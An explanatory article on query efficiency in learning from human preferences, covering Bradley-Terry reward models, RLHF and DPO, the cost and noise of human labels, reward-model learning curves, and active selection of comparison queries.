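# Query efficiency in learning from human preferences

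## What does a comparison teach, and why are comparisons scarce?

Learning from human preferences is a method of training machine-learning systems on people's choices between examples of behaviour. A person compares two examples, such as two short films of a simulated robot or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. Enough of these choices can replace a formula for good behaviour in the many tasks where nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot could score highly on a simple function without doing what anybody wanted.

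A query is a request for a rater to say which of two behaviours or responses is better, and a label is the rater's answer. Labels take human time, so much research addresses query efficiency, which is how good a result a system reaches for a given number of labels.

Researchers ask for comparisons rather than more detailed feedback mostly because people find comparisons easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Scoring a single answer is also hard. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 lawyers judge legal documents that a language model had deliberately written at three levels of quality. Lawyers who compared two documents picked the higher-quality one 67% of the time. Scoring documents one by one against a checklist took more than twice as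 long, and the better document received the higher score only 54% of the time. Some of the accuracy advantage of comparisons may be due to length, since the better documents tended to be longer and the lawyers tended to favour longer documents.

### The loop

Christiano and colleagues run three processes at the same time. The policy, which is the system in training, acts in its environment. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from this behaviour and shows them to a rater in pairs. The rater picks one, calls them equally good, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair. Meanwhile, the program trains a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour, to fit all the labels collected so far. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in pursuit of a high score from the reward model. As the policy's behaviour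 changes, the raters receive clips of the new behaviour.

Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Paying a person to score all of it would be too expensive, so a reward model does the scoring instead.

For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, sample two answers to each prompt, and ask raters to choose the better one. They often build the reward model from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. During reinforcement learning, they penalize drift from the starting model because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text resembling what the raters saw.

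Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores. For a robot clip, the score is the sum of the rewards at each moment, so a single label covers everything that happened in the clip.

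Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to what the rater actually chose. Over all labelled pairs it is

loss = −Σ [ μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) log P(B preferred to A) ]

where μ puts a weight of 1 on the rater's choice and 0 on the other item, or one half on each after a tie. In the example, a rater who picks A produces a loss of −log 0.73, about 0.31. A rater who picks B produces a loss of 1.31, and the correction to the gap between the scores is 2.7 times as large (0.73 against 0.27). Surprising answers move the model most. Some surprises are slips, though, and Christiano and colleagues guarded against them by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which stops the model from ever predicting a choice with more than 95% confidence.

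Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the RLHF objective with its drift penalty has an exact solution. In that solution, an answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model. DPO puts this expression into the loss above and trains the policy to minimize it.

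### At most one bit

An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) name this limit as the main drawback of comparisons relative to demonstrations, which are harder to give but far more informative. Learning would still be fast if every answer delivered a full bit. In their example, a self-driving car has to find out how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. Seven answers that each halved the range would fix the speed to within a tenth of a mile an hour. But the first question would be whether the owner prefers to merge at 24.9 or 25.1, and no human passenger can tell those speeds apart, so the answer would be a guess and give no information.

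Real answers fall short of a bit for two reasons. Some are predictable. If the reward model correctly assigns a 99% probability to the rater choosing A, the answer conveys only about 0.08 bits on average. Others are unreliable. Suppose the true scores of two items differ by one point, but the reward model gives each item an equal chance of being the better one. Both answers are then equally likely beforehand, as a one-bit answer requires. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the rater favours the better item only 73% of the time, so the answer conveys just 0.16 bits about which item is better. With a true gap of three points, the rater is right 95% of the time and an answer conveys 0.72 bits.

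A predicted probability of one half may mean that the reward model lacks data, which is epistemic uncertainty and can be reduced with more labels. It may also mean that raters split evenly, which is aleatoric uncertainty and will remain however many labels are collected. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wasted query. The prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, and the two responses were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater can choose between them, but the choice reveals almost nothing about what makes a good answer.

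A comparison loses more information when the responses are long. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, observe that one long response is rarely better than another in every respect. A rater might weigh an error in one against clumsy writing in the other, but the comparison records only which response the rater chose.

### Labels, steps and computing

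Query efficiency counts only human labels. Researchers in reinforcement learning often measure efficiency by environment steps, the number of actions a policy takes before it performs well, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did. For the rest, the policy had only the reward model, which required no further human time.

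Methods that save labels often use more computing. The method of Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, writes sixteen responses to every prompt and sends two of them to a simulated rater. It chooses the two using uncertainty estimates from 100 extra pairs of small networks attached to the reward model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the result a conventional method achieved with 200,000. That tenfold saving doesn't count the computing used to generate the fourteen responses per prompt that the rater never sees. A simpler way to trade computing for labels is to collect labels in rounds and retrain between them, so that raters always judge fairly recent behaviour. Shorter rounds give better policies, but each round requires another training run. DPO, by contrast, reduces computing but still needs people to make the comparisons.

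### The price of a label

People can label short robot clips quickly. Contractors in the 2017 experiments averaged three to five seconds per query, and one simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in less than an hour.

Text takes longer to compare because someone has to read it. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) cites a summarisation system that needed a little under 100,000 comparisons. It estimates that 100,000 would take over four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes per pair of summaries and a 40-hour week without holidays. The same number of robot clip comparisons, at four seconds each, would take under three weeks.

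Their five-minute figure was an assumption, and later measurements fall both above and below it. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how individual raters judge chatbot conversations, 21 people averaged just under a minute per judgement, excluding idle pauses. When they also explained their reasoning aloud, the total rose to about six minutes. CH-Wang and colleagues used long responses to difficult questions about a source document, and simply choosing between two of them took about seven minutes. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from a very large preference dataset, took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. Together, these annotators, who numbered fewer than 20, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 100,000 labels would take them about 33 to 50 weeks.

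Cost estimates vary as much. The Skywork team put its cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, which is the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project divided by the number of examples it produced. That figure is rough and covers only labour. At that rate, 100,000 labels would cost $130,000.

Experts cost far more, and how much more depends on what they have to read. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues spent a median of 1.92 minutes on a comparison. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they had recruited them, so each label cost about $4 or $32. Two minutes is quick for legal work, and the researchers suspect that some of the speed came from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on real professional tasks that take an expert seven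 hours on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that experts needed over an hour for each comparison. They estimate that reviewing one piece of work costs $86, based on median wages that probably understate what such experts charge. At an hour each, 100,000 comparisons would take one expert 48 years of full-time work.

Both expert studies collected judgements to evaluate models rather than train them, but labelling the same material for training would take as much reading. The more expensive labels are also still uncertain, since GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If developers use this method to train policies on long professional work, the cost per label will be closer to GDPval's than to that of the robot clips.

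### Where labels can be saved

One way to use fewer comparisons is to choose more carefully which responses to compare. For the prompt about drinking water, Asghari and colleagues' method could pick "positive" and "Neutral." from the same sixteen responses, and a rater's choice between those two is informative.

How much a comparison teaches also depends on how the answer is used. CH-Wang and colleagues asked raters to mark the passages they liked and disliked as well as choosing a response, which raised the time per pair by only 9%, to 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite supplied a new training pair in which the revised version was preferred. Human judges rated the resulting model well above one trained on the plain choices. Most of the gain remained when the researchers trained both models on the same number of pairs, so it came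 mainly from clearer contrasts within pairs rather than from having more of them. Other methods leave the rater's task unchanged and use the reward model to label pairs that nobody has judged.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on what the model knows before the first query. Gleave and Irving cite a language model that needed only 5,000 comparisons to learn a style of writing that people preferred to the original 88% of the time. It needed so few because it had already learned to write from unlabelled text. For robots, Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations to form a rough idea of what a person wants, then refine it with comparisons.

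Finally, a language model can replace the human rater. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that a model can write a pair of responses and judge them for one to two cents, roughly a hundredth of what people would charge. At that price labels are hardly scarce, provided the model's preferences are close enough to the ones people would have expressed.

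## How does a reward model's accuracy grow with the number of labels?

The value of saving a label depends on how much that label would have improved the reward model. Researchers measure this with a learning curve. They train the same reward model on increasingly large sets of labelled pairs, then test each version on pairs held out of training. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the item the rater chose, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

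### Measured curves

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured an early curve of this kind in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8.

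Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did the same for a chatbot at the AI company Anthropic. Their seven reward models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model saw every comparison only once, so its accuracy partway through training also showed what a smaller dataset would have achieved. For comparisons of helpfulness, they fitted the formula

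accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the labels adds about one point, close to the OpenAI figure, and doubling the model's size adds half a point.

The two projects produced different estimates of how much a larger model helps. In the summarisation work, doubling the model's size helped about as much as tripling the labels. By Anthropic's formula, doubling the size helps only as much as 40% more labels would. Bai and colleagues also trained their models on the summarisation data but found no simple formula there, because the curves changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion.

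Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) later found, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, that the slope depends on the dataset. They compared four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs, using models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Gains were largest on SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of answers, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. On all four datasets the larger models gained less from each doubling.

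In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the curve to 15 million pairs by using existing votes on the forum StackExchange. For each pair of replies to the same question, they treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They then measured the cross-entropy loss on other tests. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On questions with checkable answers, the largest model improved on all six tests and the smallest on none.

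On tests of people's tastes, however, more data didn't help a model of any size. The researchers suspect that style explains this, because their models relied less on length and formatting with more training, while some of the tests' raters still rewarded both. After the researchers corrected for style, the largest model did better than the next largest on most of these tests, but more data still didn't help.

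How accuracy grows with more labels on one kind of test is weak evidence of how it grows on another. Shen and colleagues found that more labels often did not raise scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and sometimes lowered them. Training on the SafeRLHF dataset gave the best results on RewardBench's safety questions at every training set size, and 10,000 examples from it did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

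### The price of another point

A reward model's accuracy often rises by about the same amount each time the number of labels doubles. Such gains are easy to read from a plot with the number of labels on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps multiply the number of labels by the same factor. Researchers usually plot accuracy this way. Asghari and colleagues, who use a logarithmic axis to plot a policy's win rate, point out that an ordinary axis hides differences between methods.

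Each doubling of the number of labels adds the same amount of accuracy, so each further percentage point requires many more labels than the last. By Anthropic's formula, a reward model with 100 billion parameters reaches 72% accuracy with 80,000 labels. Going from 72% to 73% takes another 76,000 labels, and going from 79% to 80% takes about 8.1 million. At a crowdworker price of roughly $1.30 per label, those gains would cost about $100,000 and $10.5 million. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data that Bai and colleagues had.

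On the summarisation curve, even a large saving in labels translates into a modest gain in accuracy. A method that halves the labels needed is equivalent to one doubling of the data, so with the same number of labels it raises accuracy by about 1.1 points. A tenfold saving is equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or about 3.7 points. Gleave and Irving remark that summarisation models do tolerably well with a tenth of the usual data, and on this curve that reduction would lower accuracy by less than four points.

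Training first on votes collected for another purpose can also make a reward model more accurate for a given number of labels. Wang and colleagues took their 72-billion-parameter model, already trained on forum votes, and trained it further on about 7,000 carefully annotated comparisons. It predicted chatbot users' choices with 66.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for a model that had not been trained on the votes. Without the votes, training on 100,000 pairs from a second dataset gave 65.1%, and 800,000 pairs from a third gave 68.1%. The three datasets differ in quality as well as size, so these figures give only a rough idea of how many labels the votes replaced.

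A reward model's accuracy may grow slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated rater and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. They measured the quality of the responses each small model selected, rather than its accuracy. For each test prompt, the small model selected the response it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates, and the simulated rater scored that response. The researchers recorded the best average score across different numbers of candidates, because selecting from too many can lead to over-optimization.

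This peak gain rose in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. On that curve, doubling from 150,000 labels adds about three quarters as much as doubling from 600. The argument for this curve treats selection as picking the largest of many random draws from a normal distribution. The expected maximum of n draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses. The evidence for the square root is thin, because in the main experiment it explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to the number of labels explained only 57%.

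### The bound for a linear reward

Statistical theory gives a definite rate for a simple kind of reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of d features, or numbers that describe a prompt and its response. These features can be the outputs of a language model's last layer. Liu and colleagues list 768 of them for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance p that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the weighted difference between their features, so fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression.

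Each label adds information about the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when the choice is evenly balanced. With n labels, the variance of the estimated weights shrinks as 1/n. Each of the d weights contributes its own uncertainty to a predicted score gap. If p(1 − p) is about the same for every pair, the typical error on pairs like those in the training set is

error in the score gap ≈ √( d / (n p(1 − p)) )

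At p = 0.5 this is 2√(d/n), so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Aouad and colleagues credit Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) with the first guarantees for this method that apply to a finite number of labels.

The formula assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that all raters share the same weights, and that their labels are independent. It also assumes that n is well above d and that future pairs resemble the labelled ones. The features are not fixed in a neural reward model, because they change during training. Policy training changes the responses, so future pairs no longer resemble the labelled ones.

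For the 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model, which has 4,096 features, the formula gives a typical error of about 0.5 with 64,000 labels and 1.4 with 8,000. An error of 1.4 is larger than a true gap of one point. In practice, cutting the labels from 64,000 to 8,000 lowered the accuracy of Stiennon and colleagues' models by only about three percentage points. Pretraining on unlabelled text probably explains much of the difference between the formula and this result. If a few combinations of the pretrained features already capture most of what raters care about, the model has far fewer than 4,096 things to learn.

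The formula also implies that gains should shrink from one doubling of the number of labels to the next, because each doubling removes 29% of the remaining error in the scores. Accuracy should level off even sooner, since small errors reverse only the order of nearly tied pairs, on which raters split almost evenly anyway. The summarisation experiment covered three doublings, too few to tell this curve from a straight line.

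A neural network may also keep improving because it learns simple patterns first and exceptions later. Wang and colleagues split their held-out forum pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer reply. Very early in training, the model picked the preferred reply in 82% of the pairs where they had, but in only 57% of the rest. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, so the model was mostly learning when a shorter reply is better.

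### The ceiling set by noisy raters

Test labels contain mistakes as well, so some of a reward model's apparent errors are the raters'. Suppose that the test labels are right 75% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The model and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

The measured accuracy is 70%, and even a perfect model would score only 75%. Each one-point gain in true accuracy raises measured accuracy by half a point.

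Anthropic's labels may be about this noisy. Bai and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of 320 test pairs, the rate expected from two independent judges who are each right about 75% of the time. In that case, no number of labels could raise measured accuracy to the 80% in the cost example above. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, since the reward model also scored several points lower on these pairs than on the full test set.

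A reward model's measured accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree with one another, which people sometimes mistake for the ceiling. Either of two raters can make a mistake, while a perfect model makes none. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 83% of the time, which is also the highest accuracy a model could reach when scored against their labels. Under the same assumption, a majority vote of three labellers would agree with an equally reliable researcher 78% of the time, and the measured figure was 77%.

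These calculations treat every pair as equally hard, but Gleave and Irving found that noise varied widely between pairs. An average of 75% can come from mixing pairs on which nearly everyone agrees with pairs on which people split evenly. On the evenly split pairs, the uncertainty is aleatoric, so even a perfect reward model can't predict the label better than chance. When Aouad and colleagues' simulated rater chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of its labels went to the response with the lower score. A reward model identical to the rater would have matched only 66.4% of those labels.

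The ceiling on accuracy also tends to fall as the policy improves. When Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both responses scored highly, accuracy dropped, partly because such responses are close in quality. In the summarisation project, labellers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest pairs to about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs, which came from a single trained policy. A reward model's measured accuracy can therefore fall between rounds of labelling even if the model has not become worse.

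### What a wrong label costs

Random mistakes in the training labels slow learning by a predictable amount. Suppose each label has probability e of being flipped, regardless of the pair. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the flips multiply the average label by (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, while individual labels vary about as much as before. The number of labels needed to distinguish an average from zero is proportional to the inverse square of that average, so n noisy labels are worth about n(1 − 2e)² clean ones.

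At an error rate of 10%, a label keeps 64% of its information. It keeps 25% at an error rate of 25%, and only 16% at 30%. These figures are most accurate for closely matched pairs. If a careful rater would choose A over B 90% of the time, a 10% error rate leaves only 39% of the information, because half of the recorded choices of B are then errors.

On a logarithmic curve, losing many labels reduces accuracy only a little. Reversing 30% of the labels removes 84% of their value. This is equivalent to undoing 2.6 doublings of the number of labels, which lowers accuracy by about three points on the summarisation curve. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in their four datasets, models kept 92% to 95% of their peak accuracy on the two most resistant. For a model that starts at 70%, keeping 95% means losing 3.5 points. On Anthropic's dataset, one 7-billion-parameter model kept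 only 79%, which would lower its accuracy from 70% to 55%, barely better than guessing. The researchers describe all four datasets as extremely resistant to noise, which is too generous a description given the result on Anthropic's.

Noise also shrinks the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. With 30% of labels reversed, a choice that raters would make 90% of the time appears in the data 66% of the time. A model that fits these labels well still ranks the pair correctly, but with a score gap of 0.66 instead of 2.2, so it is much less confident. Shen and colleagues saw predicted probabilities bunch around one half as they added noise.

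More labels cannot remove an error that raters share. Suppose that in 10% of pairs every rater picks the worse answer because it is longer. With unlimited labels, the reward model will learn to do the same. It will be right on 90% of pairs but score 100% on a test labelled by the same raters. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. More labels from those crowdworkers would only train a reward model to give higher scores to responses with such links more reliably.

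It can be hard to tell whether a reward model's bias comes from the raters or from too little data. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that the models' choices depended more on length than the voters' choices did, and that this dependence weakened with more data. More labels can correct the excess, but the voters' own preference for length will remain.

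Differences between raters can also bias the result. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model that treats all labels as coming from one set of preferences can produce a policy that fits the intended users poorly. If one group supplies most of the labels, collecting more in the same proportions will make the model match that group's preferences more closely.

### More raters or more pairs?

A developer who can afford three labels can ask three raters about one pair or ask one rater about each of three pairs. The rule for noisy labels gives the value of each choice, counted in error-free labels:

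| Error rate of one label | Three pairs, one rater each | One pair, majority of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.92 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

At every error rate, labeling three separate pairs once each works better than having three raters label one pair, though the advantage shrinks as errors become more common. This assumes that new pairs cost nothing to produce. At an error rate of 25%, three raters on one pair become the better choice once producing a pair costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a label. A pair of chatbot responses costs far less than that, but a pair of trials with a physical robot might not.

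Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs, and drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to check agreement. Bai and colleagues likewise expected varied data from many conversations to be as worthwhile to collect as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, but they didn't compare the two.

The best direct evidence that variety helps comes from mathematics. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 problems. They varied either the number of problems or the number of solutions to each, then had each reward model choose the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. When the total number of solutions was the same, as with five solutions to every problem or 40 solutions to an eighth of them, more problems gave better results than more solutions per problem. The labels recorded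 whether a solution was correct, so the result may not carry over fully to human preferences.

The source of the labels may matter more than the variety of subjects they cover. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested how well it predicted chatbot users' choices. It was 62.8% accurate when trained on StackExchange votes and 55.1% accurate when trained on Reddit votes. On the summarisation curve, a gain of that size takes about seven doublings of the number of labels. Training on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 62.9% accuracy.

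Discarding doubtful labels also trades quantity for quality, but in the summarisation project it usually lowered accuracy. Labels that the labellers had little confidence in were less useful than the others but still better than nothing, and excluding the labellers who agreed least with their colleagues did not help. The rule for noisy labels suggests that, if training gives every label equal weight, a small batch of extra labels helps only when its value of 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, is more than half that of the existing labels. If the existing labels are wrong 10% of the time, for example, extra labels help only if their error rate is below about 30%.

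Repeated labelling is most useful for the test set. If single labels are right 75% of the time and mistakes are independent, the majority of three labels is right 84% of the time. A real improvement of two points in accuracy then raises measured accuracy by nearly 1.4 points instead of one, which makes it easier to tell whether a label-saving method works.

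## Which comparison is worth asking next?

A computer can generate pairs of behaviours far faster than people can compare them, so developers have to choose which pairs to send to raters. Active learning automates the choice. An acquisition function scores every candidate pair, the program sends the highest-scoring pair to a rater, and the answer changes the scores of the remaining pairs.

Most acquisition functions need a representation of uncertainty about the reward, usually a probability distribution over possible reward functions. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each reward function by the probability of that answer under that function, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The Bradley-Terry model is used to calculate how probable each answer is under a given reward function.

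### Four scores for the same three pairs

Suppose that only two reward functions are still possible and that they are equally likely. On Pair A, both give the first item a 50% chance of winning. On Pair B, one gives the first item a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. On Pair C, both give it 95%. Four common acquisition functions score these pairs as follows:

| Acquisition function | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
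|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Expected value of information (points of reward) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. It averages the predictions of the possible reward functions and measures the uncertainty of the average p by its entropy:

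H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average probability is 0.5 for both Pair A and Pair B, so each has one bit of entropy. But all the uncertainty about Pair A is aleatoric, so a label for it would not help tell the two reward functions apart. Both functions give each answer a probability of 0.5, so Bayes' rule would leave them equally likely whichever answer was chosen.

Mutual information, also called information gain, subtracts that part:

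information gain = H(mean of p) − mean of H(p)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the true reward function. For Pair A, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For Pair B, the entropy is 0.47 bits under each reward function, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For Pair C, both terms are 0.29, so the gain is 0.

The same figure can be calculated from the reward functions instead of the answers. Before the query, the two reward functions are equally likely to be correct, so there is one bit of uncertainty. After an answer on Pair B, their probabilities are 90% and 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits. The formula based on answers is usually easier to compute because it needs only the predictions of a sample of reward functions. For neural reward models, a common approximation is the variance among an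 ensemble's predictions.

Volume removal comes from a geometric picture. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, then every possible set of weights is a point in space. Each answer makes the points that predicted the opposite less likely. The rule picks the pair that removes the most probability even if the rater gives the less helpful answer:

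score = min( mean of [1 − P(first wins)], mean of [1 − P(second wins)] )

This is the smaller of the two average probabilities, so volume removal ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling and also ties A with B. But the tie depends on the logistic formula. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) speeds up sampling by replacing the probability of an answer with min(1, exp(s)), where s is the score of the chosen item minus the score of the other. If a program also used this replacement to score queries, Pair A would get zero and Pair B 0.44. If raters never made mistakes, every reward function would predict each answer with certainty, and volume removal, uncertainty sampling and mutual information would all rank pairs identically.

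The expected value of information measures how much an answer would improve a decision:

value = mean over answers of (best expected reward after the answer) − best expected reward now

Suppose a robot has to choose between two routes, and each of the two reward functions gives one point to a different route and nothing to the other. Without a label, either route earns 0.5 points on average. After a label for Pair B, the robot can pick a route that earns 0.9 points on average, so the label is worth 0.4 points. If both reward functions favoured the same route, the label would be worth nothing, although its information gain would still be 0.53 bits. A developer who can express the cost of a label in points can also stop asking when no label is worth its cost. The drawback is computing time, because the program has to work out the best behaviour after each possible answer to each candidate query.

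### Measuring what a label adds to the weights

For a linear reward, a program can measure its knowledge with a matrix instead of a full probability distribution. Let z be the difference between the two items' features, and p the predicted chance that the first item wins. The Fisher information in a set of labels is

F = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where z zᵀ is the square table of products of every two entries of z. The inverse of F approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. D-optimal design chooses the pairs that make the determinant of F as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. One more label multiplies the determinant by

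1 + p(1 − p) zᵀF⁻¹z

Suppose a car's reward has one weight for speed and one for keeping to its lane. Raters have already judged 100 evenly matched pairs that differ by one unit of speed and four that differ by one unit of lane-keeping. F then has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another speed comparison would raise F's determinant by 1%, while another lane-keeping comparison would raise it by 25%.

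The formula also shows why a pair with a 50% prediction isn't always the best one to ask about. With a single weight, a label's information is p(1 − p)z². Two items with identical features give a 50% prediction, but their label provides no information because z is zero. A larger difference between the features increases z² but makes the answer more predictable, and the product peaks where the rater picks the better item about 92% of the time. A label for such a pair carries more than twice as much information about the weight as one for a pair where the rater picks the better item 73% of the time. The program needs a rough estimate of the weight before it can find such pairs.

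Many programs leave out p(1 − p) and use only the feature differences. The matrix then doesn't depend on anyone's answers, so developers can plan a whole set of queries before collecting any labels.

### Asking in batches

Choosing one query at a time makes people wait. In five simulated tasks, Bıyık and Sadigh found that computing a single query took between 79 and 189 seconds on average. With batches of ten, it took four to six seconds per query. Several raters can also work through a batch at the same time.

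The ten highest-scoring pairs are usually ten versions of nearly the same question. In the example with two reward functions, two copies of Pair B would score 0.53 bits each, or 1.06 bits in total, although there is only one bit to learn. The two answers agree 82% of the time, which leaves odds of 81 to 1 in favour of one reward function, and cancel out the other 18% of the time. Together they provide 0.74 bits, so the second copy adds only 0.21.

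Finding the best possible batch would mean checking an enormous number of combinations. Bıyık and Sadigh instead started with 500,000 randomly generated pairs, kept the 200 with the highest scores, and tried four ways of choosing ten:

- Greedy selection takes the ten highest scores.
- Medoid selection sorts the 200 into ten clusters by their feature differences and takes the most central pair from each.
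- Boundary medoid selection does the same using only pairs on the outer edge of the set.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar pairs, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

In a simple simulation with noisy answers, all four batch methods learned faster than random querying. Successive elimination did best and greedy selection worst. Choosing queries one at a time did even better, because each choice could use every earlier answer. It did poorly in two of the other tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball, probably because the search for the best query got stuck. The comparison of computing times also somewhat favours batches, because the batch methods searched a list prepared in advance while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space.

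Ten people then answered 150 queries, chosen by successive elimination, for a driving task and for the ball-tossing task. The researchers judged that 70 queries were enough for safe and sensible driving and 100 for tossing. Two of the ten had unusual driving preferences, and one of them preferred a collision to leaving the road. No group answered random queries, so the study doesn't show how many labels the selection saved. The counts are low partly because each reward had only four weights, on features the researchers chose by hand. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, used their 700 labels to train neural networks that also had to learn the relevant features.

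Simulation results suggest that selection itself helps. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used volume removal to construct queries for a simulated self-driving car. Their method approached the correct reward faster than methods that didn't select queries actively or didn't construct new ones.

D-optimal design produces varied batches without a separate step. Once a pair is in the matrix, similar pairs raise the determinant less, so they score lower. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) used this method to build batches for a simulated cart that balances a pole. The program collects pairs of trajectories (records of what the policy did) and repeatedly adds the most informative pair until the chosen pairs carry as much information as asking about every collected pair once.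 With labels from a simulated rater, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward and used far fewer queries than versions without the selection step.

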